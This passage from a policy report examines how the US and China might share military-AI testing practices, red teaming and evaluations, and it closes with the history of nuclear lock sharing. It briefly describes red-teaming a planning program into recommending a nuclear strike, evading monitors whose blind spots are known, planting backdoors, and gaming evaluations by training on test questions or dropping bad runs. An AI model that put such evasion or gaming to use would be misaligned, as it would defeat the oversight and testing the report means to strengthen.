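Bresnick acknowledges that this evidence has limits. Some authors had no connection to the army and probably little access to its secrets, and even those inside it may not have known about its latest work or been free to discuss it. Censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. Authors risk their careers by criticising the army, so Bresnick treated some recommendations for the future as signs of a current weakness. The articles are at least four years old, and China may have improved its testing since.

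The articles are evidence against the idea that Chinese experts are indifferent to safety. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the army, the defence industry or other government bodies, so official journals were willing to publish such concerns. The articles do not show whether a Chinese tester can stop an unsafe weapon from entering service. On the American side, auditors can at least check how many posts the Pentagon's testing office has.

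### Sharing words, methods and results

States that want to cooperate on testing could share their vocabulary, their methods or their results. The risk is very different for each.

| What states share | Example | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What counts as a "failure" or a "system" | Almost nothing about any weapon |
| Methods | Keep some test pictures from the developers, and repeat every trial with jamming | How careful the tests are, and which conditions the testers may have overlooked |
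| Results | The software misses one landing ship in five in heavy rain | When and how to attack |

The experts spent much of their time on vocabulary. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that where Americans said "system", the Chinese term might translate as "platform". The Chinese glossary from Tsinghua CISS defines a weapons system as an orderly combination of several related weapons and pieces of equipment that work together on a combat task, but an American engineer might call a single drone a system. If both countries promised to test "the whole system", one might test only the drone while the other tested the drone with its ground station and missiles.

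"Evaluation" can also cover more than safety. A paper on civilian AI from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, lists core requirements for controlling risk that include "ideological alignment", which an American tester would not expect.

Sharing methods carries a moderate risk. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams 2024) warns that unofficial talks on advanced AI can spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems and unintentionally reveal what a country's own systems can do. A good method for finding faults in targeting software will also help a rival improve its own. But the Pentagon has already published many of its methods. A Chinese document-sharing site offers the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook under a Chinese title, so an American expert who explained it in a meeting would give away very little.

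The Pentagon has become more worried about disclosing test results. On 30 July 2026 its testing office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision a "dangerous reversal", and she and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. The law requires the office to publish the reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

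The security concern is reasonable, since a program that can read 25 years of reports in an afternoon may well find a weakness that recurs in several weapons. But secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and Congress had used the reports to help decide which weapons to fund. Whatever its motive, the Pentagon is hiding its old unclassified results from Americans, so it will not give new ones to China.

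The white paper does not depend on that. Its list of what governments should consider publishing includes documentation standards, legal review procedures, and the criteria for deciding how rigorous a test should be and how serious an accident is, all of which are methods. The United States has published a good deal of this material, so China would have to make the larger change.

### Would common practices prevent accidents?

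A military that tests its weapons well has fewer accidents whether or not its rival does the same, and one that skips tests risks killing its own soldiers. Cheating on a ban, by contrast, gives the cheater a weapon its rival has given up. If American engineers teach Chinese engineers a better way to find faults, American crews that encounter Chinese drones are also safer.

But self-interest gives militaries less reason to test for some faults than for others. The US Navy has strong reasons to find out whether its air defences will miss an incoming missile. It has a weaker reason to find out how often they would mistake a Chinese patrol aircraft for a missile, because the first victims would be Chinese. Shared practices could do the most good here, by making such tests routine. The white paper's rule on catastrophic errors could cover such a mistake, but the experts did not specifically ask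 testers to consider the danger to a rival's forces.

Tests also take time that a commander may not want to spend. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon would take more chances in developing and buying weapons so that troops get them sooner. An American officer who believes that China skips its tests may think a 150-day trial gives up a lead, and a Chinese officer may think the same about the United States. Both may then test less than they would if they could see each other's testing.

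Neither government can see well how the other tests its military AI. Chinese officials can read the Pentagon's manual and auditors' reports about the office that helps enforce it. American officials have neither kind of document for China. Even if China published a manual, they could not tell from it whether anyone followed the rules. The Pentagon's own rules, for example, stayed in force while the office that oversees them lost most of its civilian posts.

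Some signs would be visible from outside. If a Chinese drone turned across a ship's path after losing its radio link, and another of the same type did so six months later, American officers would know that nobody had fixed the fault. After a fatal accident, a government could also show parts of its test record to support its claim that the weapon had malfunctioned. The record would be more convincing if it matched a testing procedure the government had published years earlier.

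Nobody has measured whether shared testing practices reduce accidents with military AI, and armed forces keep most of the relevant records secret. The claim that shared practices help rests on ordinary engineering experience that testing finds faults. This is enough to justify sharing methods that are already public, provided neither side becomes less cautious because the other claims to follow them, but not enough to justify sharing test results.

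### Whether any government has taken up the paper

In the two years since the experts finished the white paper, no government appears to have adopted it or said that it follows the paper when testing weapons. The American participants met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices before the meeting in Thailand and planned to report back afterwards. One participant said the Americans could only hope that their Chinese counterparts were doing the same in Beijing.

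The United Nations would be one place to discuss the American and Chinese experts' testing practices. In June 2026, states and non-governmental groups met in Geneva for the first UN gathering on military AI in general, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Just before the meeting opened, and eighteen months after the experts had finished their practices, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urged states to set up a process for developing common good practices on testing.

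The closest official step between Washington and Beijing is the exchange on testing that Bessent expected from the November dialogue. It would mostly cover commercial companies' products, and in the remarks The Straits Times reported, he mentioned neither the white paper nor weapons testing. Some of the same methods, such as keeping test data from the developers, would also apply to weapons. But the people who test weapons for the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army have no known part in the dialogue.

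## Shared red teaming and model evaluations

Bessent expected an exchange on testing that would cover the general-purpose models companies build, which armed forces also use. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that, with further training, the same model can summarise intelligence for one office and help pick targets for another. Companies test such models before release through red teaming and scored evaluations. Since 2023, researchers have suggested that rival states share some of this work.

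### What each kind of test can show

Suppose a planning program recommends responses in a crisis. A red team of ten people spends a week trying to make it recommend a nuclear strike, and finds that it does so when they tell it that all communications will fail in five minutes. The engineers now know that the program can fail and what to fix. They still don't know how often it would fail in a real headquarters, because the team was deliberately trying to make it fail. If the team had found nothing, that would not have proved the program safe, because the team might only have run out of time or ideas.

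In an evaluation, testers would give the same program a fixed set of, say, 1,000 crises and count its recommendations. If it recommends a nuclear strike in 12 of them, the true rate for crises of that kind is probably between 0.6 and 2.1 percent. The engineers can repeat the evaluation after every update, or run it on a competing program and compare the results. But if none of the 1,000 crises includes a deadline, the evaluation will miss the fault that the red team found. Good testers therefore turn each red-team discovery into a few hundred new test cases.

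Red teaming and model evaluations both depend on prompting a model and watching what it does. Shoker and colleagues warn that nobody can ask enough questions to reveal everything the largest models can do, because those models have trillions of parameters.

A government could also show a rival a result such as "1.2 percent" more safely than one such as "Tell it that communications are about to fail," because the rival would learn very little from the percentage but would learn what to try from the instruction.

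### Proposals to use them between rivals

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and a research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, held for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants listed measures that could reduce the dangers AI creates between states, including joint red-teaming exercises and the sharing of datasets and evaluations, as well as hotlines and incident sharing. Companies could carry out some of these measures themselves.

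States dislike revealing what their technology can do, but the workshop's report argues that research on a model's safety is separate from research on its performance. For example, refusing to explain how to build a bomb is a safeguard, while being able to explain nuclear physics is a capability. AI companies often publish their safety research while keeping their performance research secret, and governments might do the same. The report lists no author from a Chinese institution, though some participants stayed anonymous, so the workshop is poor evidence of what Beijing would accept.

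In the 2024 article, two researchers from OpenAI and two from the Berkeley lab compare such sharing to the military data exchanges of the Cold War. They doubt that states will accept a code of conduct for military AI without a scientific baseline, because each could bluff about its own systems. Test results could supply that baseline, and might either confirm that a danger is real or show that people had exaggerated it.

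The authors would start with private exercises, run like diplomatic war games, in which each side watches the other's model respond in a controlled setting. If trust grew, the two sides could exchange questionnaires about their datasets and their red teams' prompts. The authors point out that watching a model's answers reveals less about how it was built than access to its design would. They cite a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, where several companies let visitors try to make their models misbehave, as a sign that companies accept this limited exposure.

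The Cold War comparison holds only in part. Russia stopped sharing data about its forces under the Vienna Document in 2023, but according to the article, it kept exchanging information about missile launches with the United States during the war in Ukraine. This is probably because both countries need launch notices, since an unexplained missile on a radar screen endangers the country that fired it. A notice that an AI model sometimes escalates could be useful in the same way. But governments can check a launch notice within minutes using radar and satellites, while they have no comparable way to check a test score, which also goes out of date with the next software update.

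MacCarthy and Schonander made a more modest proposal for Brookings in July 2026. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and describe how they test models before release. The agenda would include models that help hackers, models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and errors that could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure. They call for "parallel" action, a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Neither side would adopt a test in return for a concession, so neither could accuse the other of breaking a promise. However, if one delegation brought detailed papers and the other brought only generalities, the first would have no grounds to complain.

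### What Bessent expects to exchange

Bessent's plan is close to the Brookings version. In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November 2026, he said the Americans expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. The exchange would also cover "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

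The first phrase covers models before release, not weapons. After companies release models, armed forces adapt them, connect them to sensors and put them into service, often much later. A model could pass every test before release and still behave differently after a military trains it on its own doctrine. The second phrase could include military use, but Bessent did not connect it with any test. The understanding he described after Shenzhen, that people should be involved in military decisions, is separate.

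In May he had named a different purpose, saying that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). A test designed for that purpose would check whether a model helps a terrorist or a criminal, not whether it gives reckless advice to a general.

In the same interview, Bessent said that Washington could hold the talks "because we are in the lead". This may have been a boast for American viewers. If he meant it, American interest in the exchange depends on a lead that could shrink, and on American officials believing that the exchange won't make it shrink faster.

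The two leaders do not seem to have settled any details in Shenzhen. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump said he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards would be good. When a reporter asked what those would be, Trump said the two had not discussed definitions. Officials would still have to decide which models count as advanced and what counts as a test.

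### Five steps from describing tests to running them together

This table lists possible steps for cooperation on testing, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Step | What each side learns | What leaks | How a side could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe testing methods | What the other side says it tests for | Which conditions its testers care about, and perhaps which they overlook | Describe tests that it never runs |
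| Exchange test questions | What the other side regards as a failure | Its worries, and real weaknesses if its red teams wrote the questions | Train its models to answer those questions well |
| Both test the same openly available model | Whether both get the same results and judge them alike | Almost nothing about either side's own systems | Misreport results, though the other side can repeat the test |
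| Each runs the other's tests on its own system and reports | How a system in real use scores, if the report is honest | How good that system is, and where it does badly | Test a safer version, or leave out the bad runs |
| Test one side's system together | How that system behaves in front of both | All of the above, plus a view of equipment, staff and perhaps the model itself | Present a special version, copy the model or plant hidden code |

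Both countries could take the first step using material that is already public. The United States has published manuals on testing. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that a think tank under China's industry ministry has published safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers signed.

The risk of sharing test questions depends on where they come from. Questions that experts write for the exchange contain no secrets, but if a red team wrote them while attacking a real system, the successful ones describe that system's weaknesses. This probably explains why Shoker and colleagues in 2024 put watching each other's models before exchanging red-team prompts, even though test questions generally look easier to share.

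Training on the questions is the simplest way to cheat, and it can also happen by accident when a test circulates on the internet. Each side could partly guard against this by writing 1,000 questions and sharing only 500. If a model does much better on the shared half than on the half its developers never saw, it has probably learned the answers. China could apply this check to an American model only if it could question the model directly.

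The hardest step in shared testing is moving from open models to a country's own systems. With an open model, both sides have the same file and can repeat each other's tests. When a government reports results for its own system, the other side cannot tell which version it tested or how many bad runs it left out. A government can easily distort an average by dropping a few runs. If a program recommends an attack in 10 of 200 simulated crises, the true rate is 5 percent, but leaving out eight of those ten runs lowers the reported rate to about 1 percent.

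Joint testing would remove some of these doubts, but so far it has taken place between friendly countries. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, two government bodies that test models, examined OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. The wider network of such institutes, founded that November, left China out. A joint test may give visitors special access to the model and the equipment around it, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that visitors could tamper with either. Early experiments suggest that a secure environment can keep a visitor's test questions private from the host, but this would not protect the host's weapon.

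### One crisis, one model, two scores

The middle step is the most promising for military AI because it can deal with war without involving a military system. For example, an American and a Chinese institute could each download the same open model and compare the digital fingerprints of their files, short codes that would differ if anyone had changed the model. They would then agree on a scenario in which a Chinese ship and a Philippine ship have collided near a disputed reef. The model would command the American forces nearby and have to choose one of four actions.

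Each institute runs the crisis 100 times because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose both get the same counts. Each then scores the actions from 0 (calming) to 10 (nuclear use).

| What the model did | Runs out of 100 | American score | Chinese score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved an aircraft carrier away from the reef | 40 | 1 | 6 |
| Sent Beijing a private message | 35 | 1 | 1 |
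| Followed the Chinese ships | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Fired on a Chinese ship | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| **Average per run** | | **2.0** | **4.0** |

The Chinese average is twice the American one although the model behaved identically. The whole difference comes from the carrier.

Something very similar has happened between people. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a closed-door crisis simulation from the 2010s, funded by the US military. The American team moved a carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was alarmed because it thought the carrier was now harder to hit and ideally placed to attack.

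If the two institutes published only their average scores, each might conclude that the other had made a mistake or skewed its scores for political reasons. They would learn much more by comparing the scores for each action and explaining the largest gap. American planners would find out that a move they consider restrained looks to the Chinese side like preparation for an attack. In most published crisis simulations, by contrast, a single research team decides what counts as escalation.

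The counts would rarely match so closely in practice. If the American copy fired on a ship in 5 of 100 runs and the Chinese copy in 9, chance could easily explain the gap. Each institute would need about 630 runs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between 5 and 9 percent. They should also run the crisis in both English and Chinese, since a model may not give the same advice in both languages. Bucknall and colleagues consider such multilingual work a particular strength of international cooperation.

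Misreporting the runs would be unwise because the other institute could repeat them. The scores are easier to manipulate. Chinese officials could tell their institute to give every American naval movement a 6, in the hope that American planners would then avoid useful movements. One way to expose this is to swap the countries and score the same actions again. If moving a Chinese carrier away from the reef gets a 1 and moving an American carrier away gets a 6, the scorers would have to explain the difference. They might have a good reason, such as the range of each carrier's aircraft.

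Each side would also learn from the exercise what alarms the other, and could use that knowledge to intimidate its rival as well as to avoid provoking it. This risk is fairly small, since the two governments already reveal some of what alarms them when they complain publicly, as they often do, about each other's naval movements.

None of this would show how either military's own software behaves, because a headquarters would probably use a model with different training, instructions and data. But each military could afterwards run the same crisis on its own software in private, scoring it both ways. An American staff might discover that its planning program tends to move carriers in ways Beijing finds threatening, and could correct this without telling China.

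The choice of model would still cause friction. Nearly all Chinese models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, while the most capable American ones are not. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, and the US government restricted the later Mythos 5 to approved American users. A programme limited to open models could therefore end up testing mostly Chinese ones and reporting their faults. Washington could avoid this by including an American open model in every round, and the administration already says it wants more of these models.

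### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues offer a more systematic way to judge what rivals can share. Their paper deals with AI safety research in general, so its findings do not apply automatically to armed forces. They ask whether cooperation would:

1. advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere;
2. improve a rival's capabilities more than one's own;
3. expose sensitive information, including about technology other than AI;
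4. give someone an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They apply these questions to four areas of research. They find that rivals can share protocols and verification more easily than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against trying to share the last two.

Protocols, meaning written procedures and good practices, carry little risk when they record what all sides already know, and writing them requires no access to anyone's systems. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often use the drafting of standards to promote their own interests. The 22 testing practices that American and Chinese experts agreed on suggest that this finding also applies well to military AI. It would stop applying if the procedures became detailed enough to describe how one country tests a particular weapon.

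Verification means confirming an existing claim, such as that a company trained a model on a particular dataset or used a certain amount of computing power. It need not reveal anything else. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of limited resolution. A rival could still plant a backdoor in a jointly developed verification tool and then pretend to comply. The paper suggests developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

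Verifying military systems is much harder than researching how to verify them. American and Chinese scientists could use a toy program that controls nothing to work out how to prove that a program contains a working stop command. To prove it for a missile, they would need access to the missile's software, and even confirming what the software does may reveal a secret. So the finding supports joint research on verification, but not weapons inspections.

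Infrastructure includes testing software and the computers it runs on. The British institute's testing software, Inspect, is already public, so using it reveals nothing about national systems. A military could check an open testing program for backdoors and then copy it into its own closed network. Shared computers are riskier, because a partner could use them to build something dangerous. A military would also be unlikely to agree to test a weapon on computers it shared with a rival.

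The risk in sharing evaluations depends mostly on their subject. Rivals can safely compare how often models produce false or biased statements. Measuring how well a model attacks computer networks is riskier because it may require knowledge of the networks. Testing techniques can also be sensitive. To find out the most that a model can do, testers look for ways to improve its results, and anyone else who wants better results can use the same methods. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" improved models' results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. A test that measures progress towards a dangerous ability can also guide anyone trying to develop it.

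Most of the interesting subjects in evaluating military systems are sensitive. According to the paper, rivals can evaluate the systems that monitor AI models with less risk than the models themselves, but this reassurance is weaker for military systems. If a military relies on a monitor to stop an AI agent from entering the wrong network, an enemy who knows what the monitor misses also knows how to get past it. Research on what makes any evaluation reliable, such as how to tell whether a model has already seen the questions, is safer to share.

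### A weakness is a target

If a military tells its rival about a weakness in a system that is in service, the rival could exploit that weakness in combat. This objection applies to any plan to share red-team findings.

Civilian red teaming is not much of a guide to shared military testing. A company that learns of a fault in its chatbot can often repair it for every user within days, which is partly why it can let strangers attack the chatbot at a conference. A military may have the same software in thousands of drones, some of them at sea and some in storage, and it has to test the repair before installing it. In the meantime, every drone without the repair has the same weakness. Even after all the drones are updated, the rival still knows what it learned, and a related fault may survive in the next version.

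Sharing could even make each country's own testing worse. A red team that expected the other government to read its report would have a reason to leave out the worst findings, which its own commanders most need to see. For all these reasons, a military will normally keep such findings secret. The Pentagon's decision in 2026 to withdraw even its old unclassified test reports shows how strong this tendency is.

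Shoker and colleagues argued in 2024 that openness about weaknesses also has a military benefit, because if a disclosed fault later causes an incident, the country's claim that the system malfunctioned is more believable. This is true, but the country benefits only after an accident, and the danger begins as soon as it discloses the fault. Disclosure also gives a country a ready excuse for a deliberate attack that resembles the known fault.

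A government could keep most of the benefit with a sealed record, describing each serious fault in a separate file and giving its rival only the file's digital fingerprint. If the file includes enough random text to prevent guessing, the fingerprint reveals nothing about its contents, but the rival can use it later to check that nobody has changed the file. If an uncrewed American ship turned into the path of a Chinese frigate in May, for example, Washington could open a file sealed in January to show that its engineers already knew about the fault.

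The two sides would have to limit the number of sealed files, because a dishonest government might seal hundreds of invented faults and open whichever one suited the occasion. Even an honest government's file would also prove that its officers had sent the ship to sea knowing about the fault. Lawyers would probably object, and opening the file would still reveal the weakness. Sealed records might work for a few serious faults that officers were already repairing, but they would not lead rivals to exchange red-team reports routinely.

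### Methods without the findings

The usual reply to the objection is that rivals can share their methods for finding weaknesses without sharing the results. That works for general advice, most of which is already published. It also works for the crisis simulation, because each side can apply the method to systems the other never sees.

The reply becomes less convincing as the methods become more specific, because testers often learn what to test from earlier failures. If a navy adds an unusual test involving fishing boats with their lights off, a careful reader of its list will suspect that something once went wrong with such a boat. A detailed list of methods can therefore reveal much of the findings.

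A rival that obtained a copy of the other side's equipment could also use a good testing method to find its faults faster. China held an American underwater drone for five days in 2016, and armies constantly lose drones in war. But a country with skilled engineers would find many of the faults without foreign help, so refusing to discuss ordinary testing methods would give little protection.

The 2023 workshop's distinction between safety and performance also fits a chatbot better than a weapon. Teaching a chatbot to refuse questions about bombs does not make it more capable, whereas a targeting program that stops confusing ferries with warships becomes both safer for civilians and more dangerous to the enemy's navy. The distinction holds best for features that make a system do less, such as a stop command, a limit on where a drone may fly, or a label on AI-written text. Methods for testing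 such features are the best to share because they help a rival restrain its weapons more than they improve its targeting.

### Should civilian systems come first?

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep military systems off the agenda for now. Their list of topics includes none, and they consider red lines on autonomous military escalation too ambitious for the next round. Experts who test commercial models can share much more with each other than officers who handle secrets can, and they can get useful results without first settling what each country's armed forces may do. Because armed forces adapt commercial models, they would still get some of the benefit.

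MacCarthy and Schonander also point to the Geneva meeting of May 2024, which concentrated on military AI. Washington sent mainly technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. But this shows a mismatch between the delegations, not a problem with the subject. They worry that Beijing might send a senior party leader to the new talks, which could cause the same trouble even if the talks were about chatbots.

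Other experts address military questions directly. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses in national security. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only people be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command networks or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wanted explicit red lines around nuclear weapons and nuclear command, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed these ideas.

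The two countries may also find it easier to agree on the most dangerous weapons than on ordinary technology. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that cooperation on AI could have better prospects in the nuclear field than in other areas. The Lima statement fits this view, because Biden and Xi reached it while their governments' dialogue on AI had stalled, without first building trust through civilian testing.

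The case for starting with civilian systems is stronger for testing than for promises. Two presidents can agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons without showing each other anything, but joint testing requires some disclosure, and the two sides can disclose very little about weapons. However, a purely civilian programme may never test how models behave in military use. A model can refuse every request from a terrorist and still advise an admiral to shoot first. If officials then cited the civilian exchange as proof that they were dealing with AI risk, military testing could be delayed for years.

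With an open model, the two sides could include those questions in shared tests without including any weapons. To test Sisson's rule about cyber attacks, they could build a simulated computer network with a port, a power company and a nuclear command post. They would send an AI agent built on the model into the port's part of the network and count how often it strayed into the other two. American and Chinese testers could run this in civilian laboratories, publish the results and debate them. Each military could then privately test its own agents on the same network.

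## When rivals shared nuclear safety technology

Governments have had to decide before whether to make a rival's weapons safer. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about a lock that stops anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. Two decades later the United States refused to help China with the same kind of lock. In the 1990s a wider exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended amid accusations of espionage.

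### A lock inside the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded switch inside a nuclear weapon. It keeps the arming circuit disconnected until someone enters the right code. The soldiers who look after the weapon do not know the code, and their superiors send it only with an order to use the weapon. Later models also shut down after a few wrong guesses. If the code has six digits and the lock allows five attempts, a thief has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing it.

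PALs do not protect against accidents such as fires and plane crashes. Designers rely on other features for that, including one-point safety, which means that the weapon will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at any single point.

The United States first wanted the locks because of its allies. By 1961 it had sent about 500 nuclear warheads to Europe, according to the notes of a *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make a "psychotic attempt to fire one", a phrase quoted by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. President John F. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. Some military leaders disliked the locks because they might jam in a war and would make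 commanders more dependent on Washington. Kennedy nevertheless issued the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) in June 1962, ordering locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units.

### What Washington told Moscow

The United States told the Soviet Union almost at once about permissive action links (PALs), the locks on its nuclear weapons. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American safeguards against unauthorised use in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. They say it could do so because both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to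 explain without revealing weapons secrets.

The United States gave up very little by sharing nuclear lock technology. A lock on a Soviet missile could stop a rogue officer from destroying an American city, but it would not make the missile more accurate or its warhead more powerful. In a war, it might even delay the Soviet crew.

It is harder to tell whether the information made a difference. The Soviet Union later built blocking devices, but its leaders distrusted their officers and might have built them without American advice. The episode is therefore better evidence that a state will share a safety idea with a rival than that sharing prevents accidents.

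### China asks for the lock

In 1982, Chinese scientists asked Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, for help with PALs when he visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew had been one of two consultants who looked into such locks for Congress in 1960. He was travelling as a private citizen, but he took home pieces of rock from the site for Los Alamos to analyse.

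According to Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Agnew passed the request to the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories. Officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak. The treaty forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to build them. China already had nuclear weapons, and explaining a lock would not have given it control over any other weapons.

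By then the idea of the lock had been public for almost twenty years. The Chinese scientists presumably wanted to know how to build a working one, which would have required much more detail than the United States had given the Soviet Union.

### The laboratory exchanges

Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and led the laboratory's contacts with China in the 1990s. In February 1994, scientists and officials from China's nuclear weapons programme visited the three American weapons laboratories. They also asked to see the Nevada Test Site, since Americans had visited China's test site at Lop Nur again in 1990, but the Department of Energy refused. Hecker went to China in March and October.

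He and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on making their weapons reliable and relied mostly on careful handling for safety. The weapons did not seem to have one-point safety, and China apparently had not yet introduced insensitive explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or crash. The Americans thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

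The Chinese proposed joint work on subjects including lasers, computing, the physics of shock waves, and the protection of nuclear materials, and showed particular interest in weapons safety. Some of this work could also have helped them design warheads. Hecker wanted to start with basic science to build trust, and to include weapons safety. But the State Department limited the first projects to nonproliferation and safeguards, which are ways to guard and count nuclear materials. Officials from six government bodies supervised the contacts. Many in Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese help to missile and nuclear programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

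The resulting programme was useful but narrow. The two sides held five large workshops in its first two years, and in June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear materials. They did not work together on warhead safety or PALs.

The United States had some reason for caution. Chinese scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. He learned only later that China had carried one out that same week. According to research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, that test was for a more advanced generation of warheads that would eventually let China put several on one missile. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate insensitive explosives, which are less likely to detonate by accident. The same series of tests thus made China's weapons both safer and more capable.

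### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee began to look at the weapons laboratories too. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a modern American submarine warhead.

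The committee's classified report of January 1999 concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. In March The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors charged Lee with mishandling secrets but never with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count. China cut off contact with the American laboratories.

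A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the head of American intelligence. It found that China had obtained secret weapons information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel concluded that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also found that scientific contacts might help with safety and nonproliferation, and urged a separate assessment of them. Scholars at Stanford University judged some of the Cox Report's facts wrong and several of its conclusions unwarranted.

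Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He has a stake, since he ran the laboratory during many of the years in question, but the dates support part of his defence. The informant came forward in 1995, before the joint workshops began in 1996, so the workshops cannot have been the source of the W88 leak, though earlier visits are harder to rule out.

Sceptics can find a better argument in Hecker's own account. He believes the Chinese mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer codes, and that this knowledge would stay useful longer than any single secret. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories along similar lines. If he is right, close contact could have helped China's weapons programme even if the Americans revealed no secrets.

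Refusing to cooperate also had drawbacks for the United States, which lost one of its few ways to see into China's programme and did not prevent China from getting help elsewhere. Chinese weapons scientists had worked with Russian laboratories since the early 1990s, mostly on the science behind weapons, and seem to have continued for decades.

From 2003, American officials tried to restart the exchanges. The Chinese general in charge wanted a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "mutually beneficial". The two countries kept cooperating on civilian nuclear security and opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement even on that subject, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped hold unofficial talks at the centre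 in July.

### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied why the United States helps some nuclear rivals with safety but not others. His paper *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia.

Ding's answer depends on how complex the technology is. A country can share a simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a warhead, in a speech, and its rival's engineers can work out their own version. Complex safety technology also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers learn by working together and cannot fully write down. An engineer who helps a colleague fit a modern lock must discuss the circuits around it, which are among the most secret parts of the weapon. Governments will therefore share complex technology only if their scientists have already worked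 together enough to trust each other and know what they can safely discuss.

| Rival | What it might have received | Contact between scientists | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The basic idea of the lock | Little, and little needed | The United States shared it |
| Russia, after 1991 | Help with the safety and security of warheads and materials | Years of close work between laboratories | The United States shared a good deal |
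| China, 1990s | Modern locks and warhead safety | New and closely supervised | The United States shared only ways to protect materials |
| Pakistan, around 2001 | Modern locks | Very little | The United States paid for training and equipment but kept the locks to itself |

Ding's theory fits the Chinese case well, but so do other explanations. After the Soviet collapse, Washington feared that Russian weapons or materials would go missing, whereas Hecker found no similar turmoil in China. China also stood to gain more than Russia from equal access, because it had conducted only about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States. Four cases are too few to fully separate the effect of complexity from those of need, politics and the size of the rival's gain. Unlike the other explanations, Ding's theory explains why Washington told Moscow about the locks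 at one of the worst moments of the Cold War.

### Is a test an idea or a machine?

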